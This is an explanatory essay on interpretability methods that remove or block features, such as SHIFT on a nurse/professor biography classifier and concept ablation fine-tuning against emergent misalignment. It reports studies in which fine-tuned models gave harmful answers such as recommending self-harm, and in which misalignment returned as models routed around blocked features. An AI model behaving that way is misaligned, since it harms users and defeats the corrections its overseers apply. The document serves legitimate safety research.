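# When human judgments about irrelevant features encode mistaken causal assumptions

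## What it means to edit a model by removing features

Feature removal changes how a trained neural network behaves without collecting new training data. A person looks at which properties of the input the network responds to internally, decides which ones should not affect the answer, and switches those off. The technique comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. It is most attractive when the training examples don't determine what the network should have learned.

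The problem can be seen in a classifier that predicts from a short biography whether someone is a nurse or a professor. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built one from the 397,340 online biographies that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) had gathered for *Bias in Bios*, a study of gender bias in predicting people's occupations. In a typical nurse's biography, words like "surgery" and "patient" indicate the job, while "she" and a first name indicate the gender. Marks and colleagues trained the classifier on an ambiguous set of only female nurses and male professors, so gender and profession fit the labels equally well. They tested it on a balanced set, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

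On the ambiguous set, a rule that reads gender and a rule that reads profession give the same answer for every biography. Further testing on biographies of that kind will never tell them apart, and they first disagree when a male nurse turns up. (The trained classifier did in fact sort mostly by gender.)

Most methods for correcting this kind of error need labelled examples in which the two signals disagree, such as male nurses. Marks and colleagues point out that such examples are not always available. They give the case of a language model that learns from human ratings on easy tasks and then has to work on hard ones. On the easy tasks, the raters may approve of exactly the answers that are good, so no one can tell from the ratings whether the model has learned to give good answers or answers that raters approve of.

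The remaining option is to edit the classifier itself. An overseer, the person or stand-in model that decides what to remove, can inspect the classifier's internals and remove whatever responds to gender. Marks and colleagues call their version of this SHIFT, and it removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender. But an overseer who calls something inside a model irrelevant is making a causal claim, which can be wrong.

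### Features and sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or piece of a word. An overseer learns little from reading the entries of that list (the neurons) one at a time, because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A common explanation is that models represent more properties than they have neurons, so they represent each property as a direction across many neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this is still a hypothesis.

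A feature is a direction or unit inside a model that responds to some recognisable property of the input, such as a feminine pronoun. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which changing a feature must also change the behaviour connected with the property. An overseer cannot start from the stricter definition, because part of the overseer's task is to find out whether a feature affects the output.

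A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that looks for such directions without anyone naming them in advance. It rewrites an activation x as a sum:

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + fₙ(x)vₙ + b + ε(x)

Each v is a direction of length one that is the same for every input. Its coefficient is never negative and measures how strongly that feature is present on a given input. Nearly all the coefficients are zero for any one input, which is what "sparse" means. The term b is a constant, and ε(x) is the error, the part of the activation that the sum does not reproduce. There are 64 times as many directions as numbers in x in the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and 8 times as many in the published SAEs they used for Google's Gemma-2-2B.

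Training an SAE trades off two penalties. One grows with the squared reconstruction error, and the other grows with the sum of the coefficients, which discourages the SAE from reconstructing an activation by turning on every feature a little. Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it.

This objective does not include meaning, so people label the features afterwards, largely by reading the passages on which each feature is most active. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an overseer can then claim only that the SAE has found one sparse basis that reconstructs the activations well. This does not show that the model's concepts divide up only in this way. Barez and colleagues have a similar worry about single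 directions, since one that steers a model towards refusing requests may be only one of several structures that represent refusal.

Removing features leaves the error term unchanged, and an overseer cannot interpret that part of the activation. In the first version of their paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) put the error term at 1 to 15 percent of the variance in Pythia's activations.

### Ablation and the indirect effect

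Ablating a feature means replacing its activation with zero or with its average, so that the model can no longer use it. With an SAE, setting the coefficient fᵢ(x) to zero subtracts fᵢ(x)vᵢ from the model's activation vector, and the later layers compute from the result.

The choice of constant matters. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, call zero "not entirely principled" for neurons and prefer the mean. A neuron's resting value may not be zero, in which case setting it to zero puts the network in a state it never normally reaches. The objection seems weaker for SAE features, which are off most of the time, and Marks and colleagues used zero for the biography classifier. Some risk remains with any constant. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) constructs examples in which an intervention pushes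 a network into unnatural states and activates pathways that are normally inactive. The result can seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis even though the network ordinarily works differently.

Ablation also gives a measure of how much a feature matters. Choose a number m that summarises the output. The indirect effect of a feature's activation a, on input x, is the change in m when someone sets a to zero:

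IE(m; a; x) = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x)

"Do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a value, as opposed to observing it. The effect is "indirect" because a lies between the input and the output, and the formula measures what passes through a.

A more general form replaces the zero with the value that a takes on a second input. Marks and colleagues illustrate it with "The teacher" and "The teachers", letting m be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A neuron with a large effect there strongly influences which verb the model chooses. (Mueller and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a positive effect in one paper is a negative one in the other.)

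For the biographies, m is the classifier's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. If the classifier gives "nurse" a probability of 0.9 on a nurse's biography, and 0.6 once the pronoun feature is off, the loss rises from about 0.11 to 0.51. The indirect effect is 0.4, so the feature was helping the classifier predict the correct label. Running the model again for every feature and every input would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effect as the slope of m with respect to a, multiplied by the change in a. The slope at a single point underestimates the true effect in some of the earliest layers, so in their experiments they average it over ten points between the feature's actual value and zero. Features whose average effect passes a threshold go on the list for the overseer to judge.

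The indirect effect cannot separate gender from profession, though. On the ambiguous set, the pronoun feature and the surgery feature can both lower the loss, and both are then listed. The indirect effect measures which features the classifier uses, but the overseer still has to decide which of them are legitimate. The measurement is also specific to the inputs used. Joshi and colleagues hold that an ablation supports claims about the effect of that edit on the prompts tested, and these prompts contain no male nurses.

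### Three causal patterns

An overseer decides what is legitimate by drawing on beliefs about the world, and a causal diagram is the usual way to write such beliefs down. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. Two arrows linking three variables can form only three patterns. In practice, the patterns differ in what happens when someone holds the middle variable fixed, that is, compares only cases in which it has the same value.

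Huber (2024), in *An Introduction to Causal Discovery*, illustrates two causal structures with examples from economics. In a chain, education raises skills and skills raise earnings. Skills are the mediator, and if they are the only route from education to earnings, holding them fixed makes education uninformative about earnings. With a common cause, family background affects both education and earnings. Background is a confounder that makes the two correlate even if neither affects the other, and holding it fixed removes that correlation.

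Holding a common effect, or collider, fixed can, by contrast, create a correlation. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) illustrates this with hospital patients. Suppose two unrelated diseases each strike one person in ten, and a hospital admits everyone who has either disease and no one else. Among all its patients, 53 percent have the first disease, but among those with the second disease, only 10 percent have the first. Anyone studying only the patients would conclude that one disease protects against the other.

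The ambiguous set also has this structure. Whether a biography was included depended on both gender and profession, so inclusion is a common effect of the two. Gender and profession are perfectly correlated in the set, even if they are only loosely related elsewhere.

Correlations alone often cannot show which diagram is right. Huber notes that a chain from education through skills to earnings implies the same pattern of correlations as the reversed chain from earnings to education. Choosing between them takes outside knowledge, such as whether education came before earnings.

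### The data graph and the computation graph

Feature removal involves two causal diagrams, and it is easy to slide from one to the other without noticing.

The data graph shows what causes what in the world that produced the data. Here, a person's profession affects which tasks and workplaces the biography mentions, and gender affects the pronouns and the first name. Gender also affects the text in other ways. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names and words like "she" and "his", their classifiers still recognised some occupations more reliably in one gender than the other. There may also be an arrow from gender to profession, through schooling and convention.

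The computation graph shows which internal parts of the model affect each other and the output. Mueller and colleagues treat the whole network as a causal graph in this sense, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a small example. The input X determines a first layer H₁, which determines a second layer H₂, which determines the output Y. Setting one entry of H₂ to zero overrides the rule that would have computed it and leaves everything earlier unchanged. The computation is deterministic for a given input, so anyone with access to the model can make the change and observe the result. The same experiment isn't possible on the data graph, because nobody can turn a nurse into a professor and observe how the biography changes.

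Causal arrows in the world and in the classifier can even point in opposite directions. Being a nurse causes the word "surgery" to appear in a person's biography, whereas in the classifier the word causes the answer "nurse". In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) insist on distinguishing causal relations outside the computer from those inside it, and they show what goes wrong otherwise. In their example, a function returns its first input and ignores its second, but in the data the two inputs are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. Someone who observes that the second input is 1 can infer that the output is 1. Setting the second input to 1 while the first varies as before, however, leaves the average output at one half. A method that scores inputs by what one can infer from them therefore gives the second input credit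 for an output it doesn't affect.

The text is the output of the data graph and the input to the computation graph. *Shapley Flow* (2020) draws the two as a single graph with a boundary marking where the model begins. In its example, the season affects the outcome only through other variables, so methods that ignore the causal links among the variables give the season no importance. Whether something counts as relevant therefore depends partly on where one draws the boundary between world and model.

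Suppose an overseer removes the pronoun feature from a classifier of professions, reasoning that the classifier doesn't need it because whether someone is a nurse or a professor does not depend on being called "she". That premise is about the data graph, but the edit acts on the computation graph, where the feature may have other uses. For example, biographies mention colleagues and supervisors, and a model could use "she" to keep track of whose job a sentence describes. Whether a particular model does this is a fact about that model, and the overseer cannot determine it from knowledge of the professions alone.

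Mueller and colleagues describe a case of this kind in grammar. Switching off a neuron that detects the word "dog" may make a model less likely to choose "is" over "are". They warn that researchers might mistake the neuron for part of the general machinery of verb agreement. The case should worry an overseer because most people would say dogs are irrelevant to choosing a verb form, but deleting the neuron would make the model worse on sentences about a dog.

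An overseer's judgment is about the data graph, and the deletion changes the computation graph. When does the first license the second?

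## Two methods in which a person chooses the features: SHIFT and concept ablation fine-tuning

Two methods let an overseer decide which features a model may use. In SHIFT, the overseer removes features from a trained classifier, and in concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), the overseer blocks them during fine-tuning. Researchers tested both on problems where they knew the correct signal, so the results give some evidence of how good the overseer's judgments were, though it is less direct than a reader might assume from the headline numbers.

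### How SHIFT works

SHIFT stands for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. Marks and colleagues begin with a trained classifier, its labelled training data, and SAEs for its layers. They find the features whose indirect effect on the loss passes a threshold, and call these features and the connections between them a circuit. A person then inspects each feature in the circuit, decides whether it is relevant to the task, and sets the irrelevant ones to zero. This may also damage the classifier's handling of the intended signal, so the classifier can optionally be trained further on the same data with those features still set to zero.

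None of these steps needs labelled examples like the male nurses, which aren't available for some tasks. For example, if every scan of a sick patient came from one hospital and every scan of a healthy patient from another, no scan in the collection would separate illness from hospital. Marks and colleagues also argue that an unintended signal is a problem because nobody intended it, even though it may predict the labels very well. A method that looks for unreliable predictors would never find gender in the ambiguous set.

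For the biography experiment, the researchers added a linear classification head to Pythia-70M and to Gemma-2-2B. The head classifies each biography as "nurse" or "professor" depending on whether a weighted sum of the model's activations is above or below a cutoff. The circuit had 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. For each feature, the researchers looked at the passages of general text on which it was most active and the words it made the model more likely to produce. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant, such as features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. That left 12 features for Pythia and 3 for Gemma.

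The table gives their results on the balanced set, in percent. "Gender" is how often the output matches the person's gender, counting "nurse" as female, so a classifier that ignores gender scores about 50. "Worst" is the lowest profession accuracy among male nurses, female nurses, male professors and female professors.

| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst: Pythia | Worst: Gemma |
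|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
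| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The oracle is a classifier trained on the balanced set with correct profession labels. SHIFT with retraining came within three points of it in every column, without using any of those labels. The concept bottleneck uses only how close a biography's representation is to each of a list of concept vectors. The two "skylines" use the balanced labels to choose what to remove, which an overseer could not do in practice.

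Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT on neurons and gave up, because they could interpret almost none of them. Even with the balanced labels, removing neurons left Gemma's profession accuracy below that of the original classifier. The neurons that matter most for gender are also useful for profession.

### The Gemma result

Removing 43 features from the Gemma circuit lowered gender accuracy to 51.5 percent, close to the chance level one would hope for. But profession accuracy in the worst group was only 50.0 percent, also no better than chance. Retraining on the same ambiguous biographies then raised it to 92.9 percent.

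The table's averages help show whether the overseers removed features that the classifier needed. Because the four groups are the same size, the profession and gender figures together imply that accuracy on female nurses plus accuracy on male professors is about 155 points, and accuracy on male nurses plus accuracy on female professors is about 149. The group at 50 cannot belong to the first pair, because the other group in that pair would have to exceed 100. It must therefore be either the male nurses or the female professors, and the other of those two groups scored about 99. The simplest pattern that fits is a classifier that leaned heavily towards one profession, getting that profession almost entirely right and the other only about half right, for men and women alike.

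This lean is unsurprising, because setting 43 features to zero changes the head's weighted sum on every biography while the cutoff stays the same. Retraining can move the cutoff and adjust the weights. So the fall to 50.0 doesn't necessarily mean that the overseers deleted much information about professions, and the recovery after retraining shows that plenty was left.

The effect has appeared in more than one experiment. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. Worst-group accuracy was 43.7 percent before retraining and 92.4 percent after. The same calculation gives the same lean here. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9 to 90.3 percent.

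This only partly vindicates the judgments. The recovery shows that something else could replace whatever the 43 features had contributed to telling the professions apart, but it doesn't show that each of them was irrelevant. Suppose one of them responded to hospital vocabulary and the overseer misread it as a gender feature. If a similar feature had fallen just below the threshold for the circuit, it would still be active, and retraining could shift weight onto it. The final accuracy would be the same, so the mistake would go unnoticed.

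Retraining compensates much less for the opposite mistake, overlooking a gender feature. Gender still predicts every label in the ambiguous set, so retraining rewards the head as much for using a leftover gender feature as for using a profession feature. Yet gender accuracy rose only from 51.5 to 52.4 after retraining, which is good evidence that the removals had covered most of the gender information that was easy to use.

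An overseer outside the experiment would be in a worse position because they would have no balanced set. After retraining, accuracy on ambiguous biographies would recover whether the head relied on profession or on some remaining trace of gender (a later section covers such traces). Refitting only the cutoff, with all the weights frozen, would at least help to distinguish a lean toward one class from a loss of information.

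### How much the human choice contributed

Marks and colleagues compare the overseers' choices with the feature skyline, which removes the 55 or 43 circuit features that most affect gender accuracy on the balanced set. Before retraining, SHIFT matched the skyline's profession accuracy on Pythia and beat it by 13 points in the worst group. On Gemma it fell short by about five points in profession accuracy and about seven in the worst group. They conclude that SHIFT's choice of features to remove is optimal or nearly so.

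This comparison is less demanding than it sounds. Any two selections of 43 features out of 46 share at least 40, so on Gemma the overseer's selection and the skyline's could differ by at most three features. On Pythia they must share at least 43 of the 55. The random baseline isn't very informative either. Its accuracies moved by at most 0.4 points, presumably because the features were drawn from all the SAE features, most of which are off for any given biography. A harder baseline would remove the whole circuit and then retrain. If that worked as well as SHIFT, choosing which three Gemma features to keep would have contributed nothing.

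The Pythia result gives some support to human judgment, since people did better than a ranking that used the correct labels. The ranking is based only on how much a feature affects gender accuracy. A person who reads the passages may keep a feature after noticing that it also relates to the job.

Critics later reran the Pythia experiment and argued that it was too easy. Ten of the 55 removed features belong to the embedding, where the model has looked up each word but not yet combined it with its neighbours. Removing only those ten gave 85.6 percent profession accuracy and 72.3 percent in the worst group, nearly as good as removing all 55, while removing only the other 45 gave 84.0 and 58.5 percent. The critics also deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a simple classifier on the model's first layer, which reached 93.7 percent, and 89.2 percent in the worst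 group, without an autoencoder.

Deleting words works only for someone who already suspects gender, whereas SHIFT is supposed to reveal signals that nobody thought of, so these results don't refute the method. But they do show that the overseers had an easy task, since recognising that a feature for "she" concerns gender takes no special insight. Telling a feature for correct answers from a feature for answers that people like would be harder, and the biographies offer no evidence on whether people can do it.

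Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used SHIFT to grade autoencoders. For each feature, the judge sees the five passages that activate it most and the five words it promotes most. It then scores the feature's relation to gender and to profession from 0 to 4. The grade for an autoencoder is

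S = (A_ablated − A_original) / (A_oracle − A_original)

where each A is profession accuracy on balanced data. A grade of 1 means that the removals closed the whole gap to the oracle. On this scale, the results of Marks and colleagues before retraining come to about 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma. The low Gemma grade probably reflects the lean towards one answer as well as the quality of the selection, which is a weakness of grading without retraining.

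The judge agreed only moderately with human labels on 60 features. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, even after Karvonen and colleagues had examined disagreements and revised the instructions. They also noticed that the judge tended to give a 0 to features that were related to a concept. In the version modelled on SHIFT, a feature that scores 0 for profession is listed for deletion, so this error removes features that the classifier may need. To limit the effect of this error, they treated any feature that scored 1 or more as related to the concept.

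Grades with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81. This is convenient for a benchmark, since the version without a judge runs in seconds. The correlation also suggests that the judgment of relevance made only a modest difference to which autoencoders did well on these tasks.

By 2026 the biography task had little room left for improvement. On Gemma-2-9B, Yin and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy of 91.5 percent for the concept bottleneck, 91.0 for a sparse linear classifier on SAE features, 90.3 for SHIFT with retraining, and 90.5 for the oracle. Their method, CircuitLasso, finds candidate features by regression instead of by estimating causal effects. A person still picks out the candidates that correlate with gender. CircuitLasso matched SHIFT's accuracy and, on Gemma-2-9B, cut computing time from 908 seconds to 107. Those times exclude the hours people spend reading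 features.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a model that has already learned the wrong rule, and CAFT tries to stop the model from learning it. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples, and it can have side effects far outside that set. Models fine-tuned to write code with security holes also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as recommending self-harm, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) wanted a model trained on the same data to learn only to write the insecure code.

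The researchers looked for unwanted directions in two ways. First, they fine-tuned the model normally, subtracted the original model's activations from the new ones, and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which those differences vary most. Second, they used SAE features. They read the passages that scored highest on each direction (and, for PCA, lowest) and picked the directions that seemed to represent misaligned concepts. Some of the chosen directions were active on text about crime, violence or secrets. For this step, they used only the training data and the fine-tuned model's replies to generic prompts, with no examples of the harmful behaviour.

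They then fine-tuned the original model again with the chosen directions projected out. If v₁ to vₖ are perpendicular directions of length one, each activation h becomes

h′ = h − (h·v₁)v₁ − … − (h·vₖ)vₖ

The later layers receive nothing along those directions. The gradients, which determine how each weight changes, lose the same components, so training doesn't push the model to write information there. After training, the projection is removed and the model runs as normal.

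In concept ablation fine-tuning, the overseer therefore makes a slightly different causal claim than in SHIFT, namely that the model doesn't need the concept to learn the task. A mistake is less final, because the concept is available again once training ends. But the model will have learned the task without it, and may not use it where it would have helped.

With PCA directions, CAFT reduced misaligned answers 18-fold for the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6-fold for Mistral-Small-24B. SAE features reduced them less. At any given level of insecure coding, the CAFT models were much less misaligned, so training on fewer insecure examples did not explain the result.

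On Qwen, kh4dien and colleagues also compared removing the directions they had selected with removing random directions or the top-ranked ones. Removing their selection reduced misalignment more than either alternative. This is better evidence for human judgment than anything in the biography experiment, because the researchers had ranked the SAE features before reading them. Removing the top-ranked ones therefore shows roughly what the method achieves without anyone reading the features.

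They also tested CAFT on two kinds of multiple-choice task in which a spurious feature matched the right answer in every training example and the wrong answer in every test example. In one, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun, which in the training sentences also fitted the gender stereotype of a profession. In the other, it saw two questions at once, on topics such as sport and sentiment, and had to learn to ignore one of them. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model mostly learned the wrong rule. CAFT raised test accuracy from near 0 to near 100 percent in some cases, and SAE features worked better than PCA on these tasks.

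The method failed when the model had to answer a question about subject-verb agreement and ignore one about pronouns, or the reverse. The researchers could not find features that belonged to only one of the two questions. This differs from misjudging a feature, because if both questions depend on the same feature, it is both spurious and necessary, and neither keeping it nor removing it is right.

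kh4dien and colleagues are frank about other limits. Reading directions takes a lot of work, and automated labelling saved time but gave worse results. Where a developer has examples of good behaviour, training on them would probably work better. CAFT also doesn't push the model towards any particular rule. It takes some concepts away, and the model may find a way around the projection or learn a different bad rule that nobody anticipated.

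### Removing a direction or adding it

Preventative steering, a rival technique, appears to do the opposite of CAFT. It adds the direction for an unwanted trait to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. Because the added direction already supplies the trait, the weights need to change less to produce it. Both techniques reduce emergent misalignment, which is hard to explain if CAFT simply deletes a bad concept.

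A reader commented on the CAFT post that the method could be acting as preventative steering, because setting the value along a direction to zero increases it if it is normally negative. Casademunt tested this by applying CAFT's changes to activations and gradients separately. Changing only the activations worked almost as well as full CAFT for one of the two models, but left the other as misaligned as normal fine-tuning did. For that second model, blocking only the gradients recovered most of the benefit. Further steering experiments were consistent with the reader's explanation for the first model, where the projection seems to have pushed towards misalignment. So a drop in misalignment after CAFT doesn't by itself prove that the model has learned to do without the concept.

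Casademunt tentatively thinks that adding a direction may suit emergent misalignment better than removing one, because the concept may be so useful for predicting the training data that training will keep pushing the model to relearn it. Removal suits spurious correlations, where the model should ignore an axis entirely. For example, a model that had learned to reverse a gender stereotype would still be using gender. But removal may require finding nearly every direction connected with the concept.

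Later experiments support the idea that it matters whether training steers a model toward or away from a concept. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports Drake and Eberstadt's work on a single "persona" direction linked to misalignment. Removing this direction throughout a low-rank fine-tune, which trains only a small set of added weights, lowered misalignment from 4.75 to 1.6 percent, while removing a random direction left it at 4.4 percent. When they updated all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model, removing the persona direction lowered misalignment from 21.4 to 9.8 percent. But steering the model away from the persona during training raised misalignment from about 24 to about 51 percent. An overseer who assumes that less of a bad concept is always better would wrongly expect this steering to help.

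### CAFT against newer methods

Several papers from 2026 compare CAFT with alternatives, and most of the alternatives perform better. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, object to the deletion itself. They argue that the problem is the link between the task and some other factor, such as a malicious persona. The original model may have good uses for that factor, so in their view training should leave it in place and only avoid building new reliance on it. Their method, GRASP, leaves the activations unchanged. It fine-tunes once, takes the dominant direction of the resulting weight change, and then fine-tunes again from the start with that direction removed from every update.

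On the insecure-code task, they list how often each model was misaligned and how often it wrote code with vulnerabilities, which is the skill it was supposed to learn. Normal fine-tuning gave 4.0 percent misalignment and 93.9 percent vulnerable code, CAFT with PCA gave 0.5 and 84.8, CAFT with SAE features gave 2.4 and 87.3, and GRASP gave 0.0 and 92.3. They seem to have taken the CAFT figures from the original paper without rerunning it, so small differences mean little. The headline ratios are also unstable, because so few answers are misaligned to begin with that a handful can change the ratio a great deal. The fall from 4.0 to 0.5 is eightfold, while kh4dien and colleagues themselves give both 18-fold and 10-fold for Qwen.

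A second experiment tests the objection more directly, because all the methods in it used the same automatically chosen direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on subtly bad medical advice, and wanted it to keep giving that advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere. Removing the direction from the finished model cut misalignment from 2.7 to 0.3 percent, but the score for following the medical task fell from 2.28 to 1.18 out of 5, and the model engaged with only 33 percent of the medical questions. This comes close to showing that the model lost a feature it needed. Removing the same direction during training, as CAFT does, cut misalignment only to 1.3 percent, but the task score rose to 2.85. GRASP cut misalignment to 0.5 percent and left the task score at 2.28. So the loss that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues warn of appeared when they deleted the direction from a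 finished model, as SHIFT does with its features, but not when they deleted it during training.

GRASP also needs human judgment. It works if the unwanted factor dominates the change in the weights, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that users inspect the direction and decide whether it represents something spurious.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, point out a flaw in many of these tests. If the wanted behaviour is narrow and the unwanted one is broad, any method that makes training generalise less will look good. They therefore paired traits that both generalise, such as answering in French and being misaligned, and tested whether a method could keep one and suppress the other. Their own method, which belongs to the adding family, uses a small set of extra weights to supply the unwanted trait during training and discards them afterwards. Across nine set-ups,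 their implementation of CAFT gave a worse average trade-off between the two traits than the best versions of their own method. The confidence intervals are too wide for firm conclusions beyond those set-ups. Still, many of the unwanted traits, such as sycophancy and misalignment, help to fit the training data, and Casademunt expected adding to do better in such cases.

CAFT also depends on which direction someone removes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested whether applying the projection to models fine-tuned on narrow subjects would erase the traces of those subjects from their activations. The direction came automatically from the activation differences in a middle layer, with no person choosing among candidates. The traces shrank modestly but remained substantial in every model.

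For some tasks, stopping training early may be enough, and it takes much less work. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that this prevented emergent misalignment in code fine-tuning, because the model learned the task before the misalignment appeared. It didn't work for medical advice, where the model learned the task and became misaligned at the same time. The code result is slightly at odds with that of kh4dien and colleagues, who found that less training could not match CAFT on insecure code.

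In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) selected features by experiment instead of relying on an overseer's reading. A feature qualifies if amplifying it makes the original model misaligned and pushing it the other way repairs a misaligned one. They chose 20 features from a model trained on bad financial advice, then penalised any training step that moved those features in the harmful direction. Averaged over six subjects, misalignment fell by 93 percent, with about a 4 percent loss in performance on the intended task. Penalising random features did little, and penalising those whose activity had changed most worked only in part, which agrees with the CAFT result that a ranking alone is a poor guide. They did not compare their method with CAFT, so it is unclear whether the causal test selects better features than a careful reader would.

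Longer training runs confirmed the worry that a model can get around a block. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more rounds on the same data, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. They repeated their search on one of these models and found new features in the same layer, not among the original 20, that could also produce misaligned answers.

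## From "irrelevant" to "safe to delete": the argument and its premises

In both methods, people removed features they considered irrelevant to the task, or spurious. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, describes SHIFT as a method in which a person removes the parts of the model that respond to "irrelevant stimuli" and thereby "refines the model's causal path". Getting from a judgment about the task (the stimuli are irrelevant) to a claim about the model's mechanism (removal refines the causal path) takes several steps, which are easy to miss because "spurious" has more than one meaning.

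### Four grounds for calling a correlation spurious

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other, for instance because a third thing causes both. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) surveyed 287 machine learning papers and found only 12 that used a causal definition. More often, papers objected to a correlation because it would not generalise (126 papers), was not relevant to the task (104), was socially harmful (80), or was not one a human would use (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons.

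All four grounds apply to one well-known case. A model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. The token has nothing to do with lungs, the pattern could fail at a new hospital, no doctor would diagnose from it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt a patient. Often only some of the grounds apply, though examples like this make the four look like one.

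Calling a feature irrelevant means it has no place in the task as the developer understands it. This need not involve a causal claim, although people often also mean that changing the feature would not change the right answer. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph from ImageNet, a labelled image dataset, in which an angler holds up a tench, a freshwater fish. The only correct label is "tench", so only the fish is relevant. But if people mostly photograph tench when they have just caught one, the angler will help a classifier recognise tench in new photographs too. The angler is then spurious in the sense of being irrelevant to the task, but not in the sense of failing to generalise.

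Saying that a correlation will not generalise is a causal prediction that whatever produces it in the training data will be absent or different where the model is used. Whether that is true depends on where the model is used, and Bell and Wang find that researchers rarely specify this. No correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, but some non-causal correlations are very stable. For example, the range of the tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon. Lighting up the night would not change the tides, so the correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, but a model could still predict the tidal range from brightness fairly well.

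Whether a feature is human-like depends on people, so it doesn't establish what causes the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied images with small alterations that make a classifier go wrong. They traced the errors to patterns that predict the label well but make no sense to people. As *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts, removing these patterns from the training images made classifiers harder to fool but less accurate on natural images. An overseer who deleted every feature that looked like noise would cause the same loss of accuracy.

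Harmfulness does involve a causal claim, but one about how using the model affects people. Online abuse often targets minority groups, so comments that mention those groups are more likely to be toxic, and Bell and Wang treat this correlation as stable. A filter that relies on it will still penalise people who describe themselves as gay in harmless comments.

The nurse and professor biographies are also a mixed case. Most nurses are women, so "she" would still predict "nurse" in most collections of real biographies. It doesn't in the balanced set because the researchers chose equal numbers of men and women. Gender is spurious there because the developers wanted to classify professions, and because relying on gender is unfair to male nurses. A developer who cared only about average accuracy on ordinary biographies might get worse results by deleting gender.

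Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, conflate two of these grounds. They describe spurious features as "non-essential" parts of the input, such as background and texture, and say the correlations are called spurious because they tend to change when the data change. An overseer reading passages can judge whether a feature seems essential, but the passages provide much less evidence about whether its correlation with the answer will change.

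### Two formal criteria

Researchers who work on language have proposed more exact criteria. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, start from the observation that context can reverse the meaning of almost any word. In a task that tests understanding of language, they argue, no single feature should predict the label on its own. With two labels, this means

P(y | xᵢ) = 1/2 for every feature xᵢ

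and any departure from one half is spurious. Even "amazing" in a film review counts. Gardner and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to classify reviews should make use of the word. It is a red herring for someone who wants to know whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

The share of positive reviews among those containing a given word can easily differ from one half. Suppose whoever assembles the reviews discards a fraction r of the negative ones that contain "amazing" and draws replacements. The share of positive reviews among those with that word is then 1/(2 − r), or two thirds if r is one half. Collecting more reviews in the same way does not bring the share back to one half.

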